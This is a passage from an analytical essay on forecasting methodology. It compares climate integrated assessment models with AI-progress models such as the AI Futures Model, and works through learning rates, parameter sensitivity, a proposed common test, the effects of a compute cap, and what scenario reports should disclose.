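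Their own method combines these. They collected 739 scenarios from 13 model families, using databases kept for the IPCC and for a network of central banks. In these scenarios, avoiding a given number of tonnes of emissions costs more the earlier it is done. If technology stood still, it would cost the same in 2030 as in 2060, so they used the difference to measure how fast technology improves in the underlying models. They fitted this improvement once as an effect of time and once as an effect of cumulative abatement.

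The fit to time gives the fall of about 3% a year mentioned earlier, and the fit to cumulative abatement gives the 14% fall with each doubling. The learning rate depends on how the fit treats differences between models. With one curve for all the scenarios it is 22%, and it drops to 14% when each model group has its own starting cost and pace. (Allowing for those differences also raises the estimated starting stock of abatement, so each doubling takes more abatement and costs fall more slowly still.)

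They then put each version into the same small climate model and solved for the best policy under cost-benefit analysis:

| Technology | Marginal abatement cost in 2020, per tonne | Marginal abatement cost in 2050, per tonne | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | $191 | $421 | 3.0 °C |
| Improves with time | $140 | $285 | 2.5 °C |
| Improves with abatement | $213 | $346 | 2.4 °C |

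The two versions end at nearly the same temperature, yet their best initial marginal costs differ by $73 a tonne.

Coppens and colleagues isolated the effect of the learning incentive by copying the costs from the learning run into a model where abatement did not affect later costs, then solving again. The learning run had 10% lower emissions in 2050, 0.13 °C less warming in 2100 and a 41% higher initial marginal cost than the copy. They regard these gaps as upper bounds, since real technology probably improves both through abatement and independently of it.

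The ranking of the two versions in the table reverses at a high discount rate, where the learning version ends the century warmer than the time version, at 3.1 °C against 3.0 °C. The discount rate also affects warming more than the speed of learning does. Warming in the learning version ranges from 1.6 °C to 3.1 °C across the discount rates tested, but only from 2.2 °C to 2.6 °C when the learning estimates change by one standard deviation.

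### Why a collection of scenarios is not a probability distribution

Modelling teams chose the 739 scenarios, often to find out how to reach a particular target, rather than drawing them at random from the possible futures. The top tenth by cost therefore can't be read as a 10% chance, and an outcome may be common in the database just because many people asked about it. Teams that submit more runs also count for more, and the average family contributed 57 scenarios.

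Models also share mistakes. None of the 2,905 solar projections described earlier had costs falling by as much as 6% a year, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Treating the spread of projections as a probability distribution would have given the actual outcome a probability of zero. The standard errors in the study of 739 scenarios have the same weakness, because they measure how precisely the scenarios identify the models' assumptions, not whether those assumptions are right. Even in the fast case of Coppens and colleagues, abatement costs fall by only a third between 2020 and 2040. Way and colleagues project the same fall for wind power in a fast transition, and faster falls for batteries and electrolysers.

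Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, separates uncertainty about parameters, which have true but unknown values, from uncertainty about the paths a modeller sets by hand and about the structure of the model. Drawing parameter values at random accounts for parameter uncertainty if the ranges are good, but not for uncertainty about structure. For example, Cai cites a finding that solving DICE in ten-year steps instead of one-year steps raises the optimal carbon tax by up to about 50%, which random parameter draws would not reveal.

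### How one parameter moves a forecast by 21 years

The AI Futures Model has a parameter, the doubling difficulty growth factor, that sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before. According to METR, changing this parameter can move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

Some simplified arithmetic shows how. Suppose the horizon has to double N more times, the next doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes d times as long as the last. If d is 1, the total is 4.5 × N months. If d is below 1, the total is

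4.5 × (1 − d^N) / (1 − d)

which can never exceed 4.5 / (1 − d). At d = 0.9 that limit is 45 months, however long the required horizon. Fifteen doublings take 36 months and twenty-five take 42. At d = 1 they take 68 and 113 months. The slow case then gets slower still, because it runs into the 2030s, when the model's compute growth falls off. The required horizon is itself in dispute, and AI Futures Project says it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to full automation.

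Kwa's model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use the time horizon. Kwa says complex models can be more accurate, but also more sensitive to their assumptions, more prone to overfitting and harder to understand.

No single parameter moves the small model's date nearly as far, but that doesn't mean Kwa knows the date better. Leaving out a parameter fixes it at some value, and his model fixes several that the larger one lets vary. The advantage of a small model is that readers can quickly find and change these choices. The extra parameters are worth including when the question needs them, as with a takeoff driven by research taste.

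AI Futures Project has since added two other ways to estimate when coding will be automated. One extrapolates company revenue. The other extrapolates the speedup that AI gives software engineers, and its simplest form has three parameters. Kokotajlo's median values are a speedup of 2 in mid-2026, a doubling of the excess over 1 every five months, and full automation at a speedup of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If today's speedup were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, full automation would take about 44 months. Even an error that large in the starting value would therefore delay the estimated date by only about two years.

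All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same forecasters guessed the parameters for each method. They acknowledge they may have leaned towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple speedup model before setting its parameters.

### A common test for AI models

Kriegler et al. (2015) proposed a way to diagnose how climate IAMs behave, given how much the models differ in detail and in how their parts interact. AI modellers could do the same with little effort, because most of their models already use similar quantities. Every model would start in January 2026 with the same software growth and the same automated share, under one definition, and would read the same yearly figures for research compute and staff. Each would report software efficiency and the automated share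 once a year. The teams would then change one switch at a time:

| Switch | Setting for the test | What the change in results measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | Hold the automated share at its starting value | How much progress comes from AI doing research |
| Software's response to policy | Copy the software path from the run without the policy | How much the policy slows research |
| Research taste and full automation | Remove both | How much the result depends on what happens after coding is automated |
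| Software ceiling | Remove it | Whether the ceiling limits the result |
| Investment | Set compute by hand | How much progress comes from growing budgets |

The second switch follows the 2006 project's design. Teams should also publish a run with their own preferred inputs, since models may agree only because they use the same inputs.

### Stopping compute growth

A compute cap shows why that second switch matters. The earlier worked example of METR's equations has a labour exponent of 0.225, a compute exponent of 0.675, β of 0.6 and an automation speed of 0.35. AI can do 35% of research tasks at the start, software efficiency is rising fivefold a year, and staff double every year. The cap keeps these settings but holds compute at its starting level.

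If software progress is exogenous, nothing happens to it, and efficiency keeps rising fivefold a year. In the endogenous version, research effort had been growing at a continuous rate of 0.80 a year before any automation gains, and compute supplied 0.645 of that. The cap leaves only the contribution of staff, 0.225 × 0.693 = 0.156. Automation still adds 0.079 for each unit of software growth g, so growth settles where

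0.156 + 0.079 × g = 0.6 × g

This gives g = 0.30, or about 1.35-fold a year. Software takes a long time to slow that far:

| Years after the cap | Software efficiency, exogenous | Software efficiency, endogenous without a cap | Software efficiency, endogenous with the cap | Yearly pace with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 times | 4.7 times | 3.3 times | 2.6-fold |
| 3 | 125 times | 105 times | 14 times | 1.8-fold |
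| 5 | 3,100 times | 2,700 times | 38 times | 1.6-fold |

After five years, the automated share is about 66% with the cap and 98% without it. A modeller who treated software progress as exogenous would count only the missing chips and conclude that the cap had cut effective compute about 120-fold. Counting the lost research as well gives a cut of more than 8,000-fold.

The transition is slow because software growth approaches its settled rate at a speed equal to the growth rate of research effort. Half of any gap closes in about ten months before the cap, but takes about four and a half years to close after it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* ignores the transition, on the grounds that it lasts only months while inputs grow quickly. That is reasonable for a mild slowdown but not for a complete stop. If software had dropped to its settled pace at once, it would have improved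 only about 4.5-fold in five years.

That study's own scenario is milder. It uses OpenAI's projections of its own spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI with a 50% chance of completing a month-long task arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI with an 80% chance arrives seven years later than it otherwise would. Harder milestones are delayed further because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the slowdown. In the study's main equation, software progress depends only on compute for experiments, so a complete stop in compute growth would eventually end it. An appendix adds human researchers to the equation, which then gives software progress of 1.3-fold a year with the example's numbers. AI feedback accounts for the rest of the 1.35.

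The settled rate also depends on staff doubling every year, which would multiply them a thousandfold in a decade. If staff instead grew by 10% a year, as METR assumes they will after 2029, software growth under the cap would settle at about 4% a year.

The split between labour and compute matters most. The earlier section on estimation described a second version that fits the same past growth, with the two exponents swapped and β at 0.51. In that version, automation makes up for much of the missing compute. Software growth settles at about 5.5-fold a year under the cap, but reaches about 27-fold without it. Kwa's ranges exclude this version, though those ranges are educated guesses.

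### Responses the calculation leaves out

The example treats the world as one developer that obeys the cap. Suppose instead that the cap covers half of all research compute and the other half keeps growing 2.6-fold a year. After three years, total compute is 53% of what it would have been and is again growing about 2.5-fold a year. If ideas spread freely between developers, a partial cap therefore lowers the level of compute without slowing its growth for long. Capped developers could also move their data centres to a country outside the agreement, or stockpile chips before the agreement takes effect.

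Developers would also respond in other ways, even under a universal cap. They could move chips from customers to research, which in the earlier example sped up software progress by about 60% at first. They would also have more reason to look for methods that need fewer experiments, which might lower the compute exponent that the example holds fixed. But a lab that can't buy more chips may see less point in doubling its staff, which would slow progress. The effect also depends on what the cap limits. Compute can keep growing as chips get cheaper under a limit on spending, or as they get faster under a limit on the number of chips.

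### What a scenario report should disclose

Most of the misunderstandings above come from information that a modelling team had and readers did not. Even the meaning of a baseline can be unclear inside a team. AI Futures Project found that some of its forecasters had assumed no deliberate slowdown although its documentation implied otherwise, and it now states that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Using the compute cap as an example, a report should disclose:

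| Item | Entry for the compute cap |
|---|---|
| What the baseline assumes about policy | No deliberate slowdown |
| Exact form of the policy | Research compute stays at its January 2026 level worldwide |
| Each input, its definition and its source | Automated share of 35%, from METR's guessed range of 25% to 50% |
| What the policy cannot change in the model | Staff growth, the exponents, the split of chips between research and customers |
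| Results from another version that fits the past | Software settles at 5.5-fold a year instead of 1.35-fold |
| The assumption that moves the result most | The split between the labour and compute exponents |
| Results by year as well as in the long run | 2.6-fold after one year, 1.6-fold after five |
| Meaning of any percentage | A share of simulations, which depends on the ranges the modeller chose |
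| Adjustments to the model's output | None here. Brendan Halstead of AI Futures Project lowered a 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 to 60% |
| Responses left out, and which way they push | Rivals and relocation weaken the cap, and slower hiring strengthens it |
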